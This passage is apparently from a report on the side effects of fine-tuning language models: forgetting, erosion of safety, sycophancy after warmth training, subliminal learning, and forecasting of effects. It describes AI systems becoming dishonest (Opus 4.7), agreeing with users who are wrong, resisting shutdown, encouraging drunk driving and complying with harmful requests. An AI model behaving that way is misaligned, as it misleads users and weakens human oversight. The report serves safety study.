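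Lyu and colleagues had more success when they added 2,483 such examples to maths training. Compliance fell almost to zero on the standard tests, which consist of short, direct requests like those in the safety data. The improvement carried over only partly to 100 requests they wrote in a less familiar form, which begin like a maths problem and end by asking for something harmful. The starting model complied with 4 percent of these, the maths-trained model with 22 percent, and the model trained on both maths and safety examples with 14 percent.

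The wording of the refusals may be part of the problem. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that models learn stock refusals almost as memorised phrases, with little connection to the request. In their experiments, a model learned to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal about as quickly as with an unrelated fixed sentence. They proposed training instead on answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request. They trained base models on either stock refusals or these explanations, then fine-tuned them on harmless data. The table shows the share of harmful answers, here meaning those that scored 3 or more out of 5.

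| Source of safety examples | Fixed refusals, before further training | Fixed refusals, after | Specific answers, before further training | Specific answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| BeaverTails | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Models trained on specific answers were safer at every stage, but much of their advantage existed before the further training. They clearly lost less safety than the other models only with the BeaverTails examples, and they lost slightly more with the Do Not Answer examples. By the end, even the best of them gave harmful answers to well over half the requests.

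### Changing the prompt after training

Another simple remedy is to use a different prompt in the product from the one used in training. Many developers use a safety prompt, a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful but safe. Lyu and colleagues found that it preserves refusals better when added only after training, even though including it in training would match the conditions in which the model will work. When they used the Llama safety prompt both during maths training and afterwards, compliance with their harmful requests rose from 0 to 18.1 percent. When they trained without it and added it only afterwards, compliance was 1.1 percent, though maths accuracy was 30 percent instead of 33.5.

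The method also worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Compliance rose from 0.75 to 27 percent when the safety prompt was used both during and after training, but was 4.5 percent when the prompt was added only after training. Maths accuracy was less than 1 point lower with the prompt added only after training. This approach also reduced the Llama model's compliance with the disguised maths requests to 5 percent, without any safety examples.

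Lyu and colleagues do not know exactly why this works. It resembles the conditional behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found, in which a model misbehaves mainly on prompts similar to its training data. If the loss of refusals is partly tied to the training prompt, a different prompt may avoid it. But the remedy protects users only while the safety prompt is in place, because the prompt does not change the model's weights. Without it, the same Llama model still complied with 11 percent of the requests.

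## Skills and honesty lost outside the trained task

A model can get much better at the task it was fine-tuned for while getting worse at others, so a higher score on that task does not show that the rest of its behaviour is intact. The model may lose a skill, or it may keep the skill but become less honest or start using the skill in the wrong places. Depth again means breadth of behaviour, measured here by accuracy and honesty on tasks other than the trained one.

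### Why models forget

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, and have studied it in neural networks since the late 1980s. As the two-weight model showed, changing one answer can change others, so training that improves contract review can also alter how the model writes code. If an update during pretraining made the model worse at code, training on more code would soon push the weights back. Fine-tuning on a dataset of contracts doesn't correct the damage, because the dataset contains no code.

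Fine-tuning can also improve performance outside the trained task, as it sometimes did for MedGemma. But earlier training had already adjusted the weights to do well on those other tasks, so changing them for a different purpose is more likely to hurt than to help.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning compared

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked whether the training method affects how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they trained some copies with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts. The reward depended only on whether the answer succeeded, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to pick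 up a can.

Six standard tests measured forgetting in the language model, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. The robot was tested on whether it could still open and close drawers.

A model that trains less usually forgets less, so comparing a single run of reinforcement learning with a single run of supervised fine-tuning would be unfair. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on tests of old skills hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. In maths, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores. In chemistry and tool use, the fine-tuned model kept some of its earlier ability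 at first but lost it quickly as it approached high accuracy on the new task.

### Looking for a predictor

Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers reproduced the effect in a three-layer network that classifies images. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing together, then on digits alone, and measured how well it still recognised the clothing.

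In the digit task, the network was shown a digit and had to name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 4, 2 and 8 were all correct. A network could be perfectly accurate in many ways, much as a language model can give many good answers to one question. The supervised runs used labels that followed one arbitrarily chosen way of answering correctly, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer.

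The researchers then fitted a curve to predict forgetting from each of several measurements. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the fine-tuned model's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in output probabilities) | 0.80 |
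| Straight-line distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, counting sensitive weights more | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest stretch in any direction (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |
| Activation change, two versions | 0.52 and 0.55 |

The weight measures did worse because large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, while small ones sometimes did. The rank of the update didn't help predict forgetting, since every method produced full-rank updates. The share of unchanged weights didn't help either, and Shenfeld and colleagues traced it to rounding.

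Surprisingly, the researchers measured KL divergence on the new task, although the forgetting happened elsewhere. If the relationship holds, it is useful to developers, who always have prompts for the new task but rarely have a full list of the old skills. The fit was looser in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute this to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, but other causes of forgetting could also contribute.

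### KL divergence with two tokens

Suppose a model has to complete "One plus one is" and only two next tokens are possible, "two" and "2". Both are correct. The starting model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1. A developer then fine-tunes it on data that always uses digits, until the probabilities are reversed. Averaging over the starting model's answers, and using natural logarithms, the KL divergence is

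0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76

If training stops when both tokens have a probability of 0.5, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The model's accuracy is 100 percent before training and at both stopping points, so it does not show this change in the probabilities. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer would reward both tokens equally, so it would have little effect on their probabilities, and the divergence would stay near zero.

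### Why reinforcement learning stays closer

A third token shows what happens when the model has something to learn. Let the starting model give "two" a probability of 0.6, "2" a probability of 0.2, and the wrong answer "three" a probability of 0.2. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. Three-quarters of the remaining answers are "two" and one-quarter are "2", so training moves the model towards 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised data that always uses digits moves it towards 0 and 1. Either result would be perfectly accurate, but their divergences from the starting model, this time averaged over the fine-tuned model's answers, are

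0.75 × ln(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.2) ≈ 0.22

1 × ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in general, discarding the wrong answers gives the perfectly accurate distribution with the smallest divergence from the starting model. They also proved that, under some further conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the closest perfectly accurate model the network can represent. They named this preference for the nearest solution "RL's razor".

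The theory doesn't exactly match the experiment, because the proof uses the second kind of KL divergence in the table, while the first kind was the best predictor of forgetting, though only slightly better than the second. The first kind would be infinite for any model that never outputs "three", because the starting model sometimes does.

Reinforcement learning might instead protect old skills because it also learns from wrong answers. To test this, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two trained the model on its own answers and two on outside answers, and one method in each pair also used wrong answers. The model forgot little under both methods that used its own answers, while both methods that used outside answers behaved like ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

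They also tested whether supervised training could do as well with better answers. In the digit task, they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. The choice of answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that Llama lost far less of its caution when trained on its own answers. It may also be why Kaplan and colleagues could teach a model new facts with less hallucination by penalising changes in its output probabilities.

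This is good evidence that KL divergence is the better warning sign, but it comes mostly from a toy network and one small language model. Nobody yet knows why a large divergence on the new task damages old skills, and the measure doesn't identify which skills will suffer. The results of reinforcement learning also depend on what is rewarded, as the misaligned o3-mini showed.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

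The starting model also affects how much is lost in fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. For each copy, they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the trained task.

Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning on a set of assistant conversations, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions, the trained skill, and about 2 percent worse on a test of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy pretrained on half as many tokens. When the researchers taught the copies to answer questions about images, those with longer pretraining were still better at the new skill but lost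 more of their old ones.

The saved copies had stopped at different points in a single learning-rate schedule, which could have distorted the comparison. So the team pretrained very small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and gave each a complete schedule. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, which did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. With enough pretraining, the extra fragility outweighed the extra ability, and at high learning rates this happened after less pretraining. Smaller updates reduced the damage but also limited what the model could learn.

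These results are another reason not to judge an update by its length, since updates of the same length can do different amounts of damage to two versions of the same model. It is less clear how many customers this affects, because the differences were small and the team did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

That model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, though, while OLMo-1B began to degrade at about 2,500. Llama-3-8B, a popular choice for fine-tuning, had about 1,900. The experiments don't establish that this ratio is what matters, but if it is, some of the small models that customers use may be near the fragile range. When a developer moves to a newer, longer-trained version of a small model, the old training settings may no longer be safe.

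### Warmer models make more mistakes

Fine-tuning can also make a model less truthful without removing what it knows. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by training models to sound warmer. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone while trying to keep the content the same. The dataset had 3,667 pairs of messages, according to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open assistants with 8 to 70 billion parameters on this dataset, using LoRA for the open ones.

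The researchers then asked questions with checkable answers. The original models were wrong 4 to 35 percent of the time, depending on the task. After the warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, or about 60 percent relative to each task's original error rate.

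The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the harder conditions. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary by the researchers' own Oxford Internet Institute, mentions the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

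A developer could easily have missed all this, even after running common benchmarks alongside the target test. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school maths, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, blunt replies. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the warm models' errors, though the researchers acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but a 7-point difference remained after adjusting for length.

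They suspect that the models learned the connection from human writing, in which people who want to be kind often avoid contradicting each other. Some evidence for this is that telling two of the original models to be warm, with no fine-tuning, also increased errors, though less and not as consistently. If they are right, a company cannot count on changing only a model's tone, because the original model already associates a warm tone with agreement.

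### Skills used in the wrong place

Some apparent losses happen because the model has learned the wrong cue for a skill it still has. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that such failures come from the way developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in one dataset happen to share a feature, the model may produce that dataset's behaviour wherever the feature appears.

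The researchers could trace this in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data. For each failure, the researchers searched for training answers similar to the faulty one and tallied which features the matching prompts shared.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a question used formal language, even if the question had nothing to do with programming. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses were in a single coding dataset. In another case, 220 examples about the model's own identity, out of 940,000 in total, made it sometimes claim that its developer had also made other companies' models.

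Two of these habits lowered test scores:

- In one maths dataset, 23 percent of the prompts used LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the other maths data. Most of the answers in that dataset called a Python maths library. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it made up the results. When the researchers added LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their meaning, it used the library 50 percent more often and its accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning on maths had not removed the habit.
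- Other training examples asked for short answers about a supplied text, under headings such as "Context:". When the researchers put 1,500 reasoning questions into this format, Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, was hardly affected.

About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples taught it to reject false claims, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained the model to test whether the examples caused these false denials. The denials decreased when they used fewer of the examples, added some about true inventions, or removed the larger dataset the examples belonged to, which taught the model to push back against users in general.

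The researchers also searched for similar failures in commercial models. The search selected 75 prompts for each model. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52 percent of its prompts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 9 percent. These rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the search looks for prompts that cause failures. But most of the failures persisted after the prompts were reworded, so they did not depend on exact wording.

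Tülu 3's training is much larger than a typical customer's, but the same problem could easily arise in a customer's data. If every training prompt follows one template, the model may tie the new behaviour to the template instead of the task. A test set drawn from the same source uses the same template, so the model would still pass.

### Business skills and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in withstanding hostile AI agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

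The target skill suffered as a result. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. Final balances alone would favor Opus 4.7, the less honest version, which finished with $7,971 at the high effort setting and $10,937 at the maximum. Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 and $2,992 at the same settings. Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals, but Andon Labs found no clear cases of the bad conduct it had seen in other recent models.

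Other differences between the versions are harder to attribute. Anthropic announced that Opus 4.8 was about a quarter as likely as its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment, but the company had also changed other things. Opus 4.8 was also somewhat easier to mislead with prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that the model reads. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi says this was probably another drawback of dropping the training. That is plausible, since the training had covered hostile agents, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

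Anthropic has not published how it traced the dishonesty or how much of it the training caused, so the case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. A company that trains a sales or purchasing agent to maximise profit could still run into the same problem, and would probably have fewer tests to detect it.

### Forgetting at Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters encountered forgetting when it used simple LoRA training, the kind of fine-tuning that many customers use. It later moved to heavier methods. Lorica, who interviewed the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, gives no figures for the size of the loss.

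Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, explains why such losses matter in legal work. He cites a 2024 study which found that the first losses from specialised fine-tuning are mainly in the ability to follow instructions rather than in knowledge of the world. Lawyers need answers that fit a particular format, jurisdiction and client, so a model could learn a lot of law and still become less useful to them.

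The company made preserving general abilities a training goal for its later model, Thomson. Chen, Parker and colleagues write in *Thomson* that specific abilities in large models usually erode slowly rather than collapsing suddenly, which makes the loss harder to notice. To catch it, the team repeatedly ran a reduced set of existing tests during training, covering the model's abilities, its default behavior and how well it kept to required formats. They kept a broader set of tests for the final evaluation. The team also mixed general data into the training and limited how far the model could drift.

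The model started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open assistant. The table gives some of the final scores, in percent.

| Area | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work, average | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Maths | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |

These precautions seem to have worked well, especially for following instructions. Chen, Parker and colleagues report mild forgetting only in coding, but scores for factual accuracy and robustness also fell, though some of these differences could be noise. The average across all tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed all three declines.

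## Whether side effects can be predicted from the training data

Some developers assume that a dataset with no visible faults will have no unexpected effects on the model. The effects considered here lie outside the subject of the data, so depth again means breadth of behaviour. Researchers have tested the assumption by asking people and AI models to predict the effects of training from the data alone. People have done poorly, and AI models have sometimes done much better, but not well enough to replace testing the trained model.

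### What researchers expected from insecure code

Before Betley and colleagues announced that training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, they surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The team showed these researchers a long list of possible experimental outcomes that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The 2025 commentary *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes team member Owain Evans as saying that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* gives the same account.

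Mixing the real results into a longer list was a good precaution, because after publication several people claimed on social media that they had expected those results. Evans's summary is only qualitative, though, so it doesn't show how much the researchers agreed. The survey was also about a dataset with a visible fault, since anyone who understood the code could have seen that it was insecure. Even so, the researchers did not expect the effects to spread so far.

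Even a careful reader of that dataset would have missed some of what determined the outcome. According to The Decoder, models trained on 500 different examples showed little misalignment, while those trained on 6,000 showed a lot, although a sample from either set would have looked much the same. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the choice of model also matters. Answer length affected the results of Rao and colleagues, and someone checking the content would probably ignore it.

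### Twenty-one researchers and 64 datasets

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested people's predictions in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used an automated search to find small datasets that looked like ordinary training data but made a model show one of eight unrelated behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and answering like someone from the nineteenth century.

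One dataset consisted of relaxed, friendly answers to everyday questions, such as what to use in taco meat instead of cumin. After training on it, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". Three AI models read the dataset, and none of them chose encouraging drunk driving from the list of eight behaviours. The reassuring tone of the cooking answers may explain this advice, but few people would think of that in advance.

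For the human study, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, most at PhD level. Each read eight datasets and chose the behaviour they thought training on each would produce. They first saw ten examples from each dataset and could open the rest, usually about 150 in all. A ninth dataset openly showed one of the behaviours as an attention check, and the team excluded the four people who got it wrong. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, typically spending two to three minutes on each.

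The team had planned to accept only the behaviour each dataset was meant to produce. With eight options, a random guess would be right 12.5 percent of the time. After the study, they found that many datasets produced several of the behaviours, so they trained the small model on each dataset twice more and also accepted any behaviour that rose above its normal range both times. On average, about four of the eight answers then counted as correct, which raised the accuracy of a random guess to about 50 percent.

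| Answers accepted | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset produced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers probably did better than guessing, but not by much. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did far better on the same datasets.

Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model resist shutdown, so under the more generous scoring a participant who gave that answer every time, without reading the data, would have scored 67 percent and beaten the average researcher. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer in most of the trials where it missed the intended behaviour, which accounts for most of its gain from the generous scoring. Ye and colleagues think training on their datasets made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with a disclaimer or a stock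 refusal. The stricter scoring marks some correct predictions as wrong, but it is probably the better test of what a reader can learn from the data.

Participants did worst on the most natural-looking third of the datasets, scoring 7 points above chance, compared with 22 points on the least natural third. They were more accurate when they were more confident, so they had some idea of when they were guessing.

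### What the human study leaves open

The study does not show how often ordinary data has surprising effects, because every dataset in it came from a search for such effects. The team also chose the 64 datasets so that their side effects ranged from easy to hard for AI models to predict. A typical company's dataset might have no notable side effect, or one that is easy to foresee. But the participants had an easier task than a developer does, because they knew that each dataset had a side effect and could choose from a list of eight.

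Some of the effects were also small or unstable. Ye and colleagues found the datasets using a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and in some cases just a few of its test answers showed the behaviour. They later retrained this model on 540 datasets from an extended collection. Of these datasets, 66 percent produced the intended behaviour again, by a standard that allowed for the effects of ordinary training data.

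Many effects carried over to other models. When the team trained five others, the largest with 14 billion parameters, 72 percent of the original datasets raised the intended behaviour in all five. The figure was 84 percent for datasets whose effect all three AI readers had predicted, and 53 percent for datasets whose effect none of them had. Some of the most surprising effects may therefore be specific to one small model. The test for carrying over was also fairly lenient, since ordinary data alone can raise some of these behaviours.

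### Forecasting whether anything will change

A developer first needs to know whether a dataset will have any side effect. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase one failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy, by more than harmless fine-tuning usually does. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. The researchers found the answers by training the models and testing them on 200 multiple-choice items per failure mode, each with one misaligned option.

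Only about 22 percent of the test cases showed such an increase, although most of the 32 datasets contained deliberately bad examples. Even bad data often leaves a given failure mode roughly unchanged, which is good evidence against the opposite mistake of believing that every fine-tune affects behavior beyond what it was trained on.

The main score for the forecasts was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which compares every case where the failure increased with every case where it did not. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the case with the increase, counting ties as half. A forecaster who guesses at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Roughly 94 of the 426 test cases showed an increase, which gives about 31,000 pairs.

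The researchers first asked 17 frontier models for a direct forecast, giving them 100 training examples and a description of the model and the failure mode. Their AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Models asked to forecast how training would affect them did worse, at 0.45. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well in the human study, was right 48.8 percent of the time on a test set with equal numbers of increases and non-increases. The two studies used different data, but its results may differ partly because picking the likeliest effect from a list is easier than judging whether any effect will be large enough to count.

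Chen, Lee and colleagues did better by splitting the question into four numbers that are available before training:

- r, how often this failure mode had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs on other models and datasets
- c, how consistently the data encourages this failure mode, as scored by an AI model that has investigated the dataset
- m, the highest such score for any of the failure modes
- q, how often the starting model already picks the misaligned answers

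A logistic regression then turns these into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = w₀ + w₁r + w₂c + w₃m + w₄q

The weights w₀ to w₄ come from fitting the formula to results from weaker models. On stronger models and new datasets, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.80, and about 70 percent of its predictions on the balanced test set were correct.

That is clearly better than chance but far from certainty. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an increase, 0 for none), shows the same. Lower is better, and the formula scored 0.134, while forecasting 22 percent every time would have scored about 0.17. Given the same four numbers in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were so far off that its Brier score was 0.206.

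The formula relied almost entirely on m, one of the two numbers that describe the data. The best guide to whether a model would become more deceptive was therefore how strongly the data encouraged the worst behaviour in it, whether or not that was deception. This fits the evidence that training on one kind of bad behaviour can bring out others. It also suggests that reading the data systematically is worthwhile when the data contains something bad, which many of the datasets in the human study did not.

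### Removing suspicious examples

If reading can identify risky data, a developer might delete it. Chen, Lee and colleagues tried this on 1,000 conversations from the public dataset UltraChat. All of the conversations had passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. An AI model used the forecasts to decide which conversations to drop, and the researchers trained four models on the rest.

On the multiple-choice questions, all four models trained on the filtered data were less misaligned than copies trained on the full set. But deleting the same number of conversations at random sometimes worked about as well. In longer, open-ended conversations, training raised GPT-4.1's misalignment score by 0.09 with the filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The filter may have removed examples that the earlier screening should have caught, but its benefit to users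 is unproven. All these results come from supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, so they may not apply to larger datasets or to reinforcement learning.

### When the content gives no sign

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data whose content is unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this in 2025. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait and had it generate data, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on that data. Willison (2025) describes an example in which a teacher with a preference for owls continued lists of numbers such as 693, 738, 556. GPT-4.1 gave the dolphin as its favourite animal before training on these lists and the owl afterwards.

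Filtering the data does not reliably prevent this. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that unwanted traits can persist even after researchers remove every trace of them from the data. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the same research, student models that learned from number sequences written by a misaligned teacher model gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

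Alex Cloud, the lead author, says in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that the team doesn't know exactly how a student model picks up its teacher's habits. The signal seems to lie in statistical patterns in the teacher's output, not in its meaning. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student share the same underlying model.

The model with two weights suggests why that might matter. Suppose training a teacher to raise its output at (3, 4) by 1 changes its weights by (0.12, 0.16). This also raises its output at (5, 0) by 0.6. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights then learns to copy the teacher at (5, 0) only. The smallest weight change that achieves this is (0.12, 0), which also raises the student's output at (3, 4) by 0.36, more than a third of the teacher's increase, even though the student was never trained on (3, 4).

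If the student's first weight had started 0.5 higher than the teacher's, the student would have to lower that weight by 0.38 to copy the teacher at (5, 0), and its output at (3, 4) would fall by 1.14. The same training data would then push the student away from the teacher's new behaviour. A language model is far more complicated, so this example shows only how such an effect is possible.

Subliminal learning matters most to customers who train on text written by another model, especially a version of the one they are tuning. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly simple traits, such as a favourite animal or tree, so it is less clear how well complex traits would pass on. But in these cases, even careful reading of the training data would not reveal the trait, because it does not appear in the text's content.

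### Looking at activations instead of text

If the text gives no sign of a trait, the starting model's activations might. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran each training example through the starting model, recorded the activations at the last token and averaged them over the examples. They then asked the model test questions while adding this average, h, to its normal activations, a, at every layer:

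a′ = a + k × h

where k sets the strength. If the model mentions pandas more often with h added, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect.

The test used four datasets, each meant to teach a preference. People and AI models had screened every dataset for any visible link to its preference, and all four had passed. A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o found no such link. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the intended animal, leader or place as its favourite.

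| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

These results are mixed, although the researchers call the method reliable. The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The one for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated New York from the answers, so that drop probably had little to do with the hidden preference. The team tried several values of k and reported the best result, which may make the method look more accurate than it would be for a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome. The method's main advantage is speed, since a prediction took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared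 with roughly 1,700 to 2,500 for the training itself.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four base models to follow one value at a time, using values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's models should behave. They then measured how this changed each model's support for 66 values. They scored each rise as a share of the largest possible rise, as Domingues and colleagues did, and each fall as a share of the largest possible fall.

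The researchers expected training on one value to strengthen similar values more than dissimilar ones, and they compared several ways of measuring similarity. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the actual effects, which is almost no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.45 when they instead compared the model's activations on answers that followed or went against each value. No similarity measure could have scored much above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effect of value A on value B can differ from the effect of B on A.

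Values that sound unrelated can evidently change together, so it is hard to predict side effects from a dataset's topic. Activations predict them better, though a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Both Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that activations can also help show where a known fault will appear.

Customers who tune a closed model usually can't see its activations. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities between values was much the same in all the models they compared, with an average correlation of 0.84. An open model might therefore stand in for a closed one, but they tested only open models.

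### Predictions that require a trained model

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues made some of the most accurate predictions, but they needed measurements from the trained model. They had found a straight-line relationship between a trait's rate in the trained subject and its rate in another. They fitted the line to four of their five models and used it to predict results for the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. In one exception, when they trained models on advice about extreme sports and tested them on medical questions, one OLMo model had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

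This method only works for traits that a developer already knows to look for. The developer also needs a line from earlier models for the same two subjects, and has to measure the trait in the trained subject after fine-tuning. A company that often retrains similar models could use the method to decide which subjects to test first.

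## How mistaken beliefs lead to missed side effects in customer fine-tuning

Nobody can yet reliably predict side effects from the training data, so developers have to look for them in the finished model. They cannot test everything, so they test what they think might have changed. That depends on how deep they believe fine-tuning reaches, which here mostly means how wide a range of behaviour it affects. Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-intentioned developers who weaken a model's safety do not know they have done so. They have no survey to support this, but it is plausible, because developers who do not expect safety to change may not test it.

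### The checks that developers skip

For each belief, the table lists a check that a developer who holds it would probably skip. Researchers have observed each of these side effects in at least one experiment.

| Belief | Check that seems needless | Side effect then missed | Measurement that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning changes only style and format | Testing accuracy after a change of tone | The model agrees more often with users who are wrong | Questions with checkable answers, with and without a user's mistaken opinion |
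| A small update is a small change | Testing a LoRA model as widely as a fully tuned one | Earlier skills fade despite the tiny adapter | KL divergence from the starting model's outputs, then tests of old skills |
| The change sits in the last layers | Retesting edits and monitors that depend on inner layers | An earlier edit stops working, though it is still in the weights | The edited behaviour before and after, and activation differences in each layer |
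| The effect stays within the subject of the data | Asking open-ended questions about other subjects | Harmful or deceptive answers elsewhere | Rate of bad answers to unrelated questions, some of them in the format of the training prompts |
| Harmless data cannot do harm | Sending dangerous requests | Fewer refusals, sometimes in only one language | Share of dangerous requests answered before and after, in every language the product serves |
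| If the target score rises, the rest is intact | Testing untrained skills | Worse coding or factual accuracy behind a better average | A separate score for each skill |
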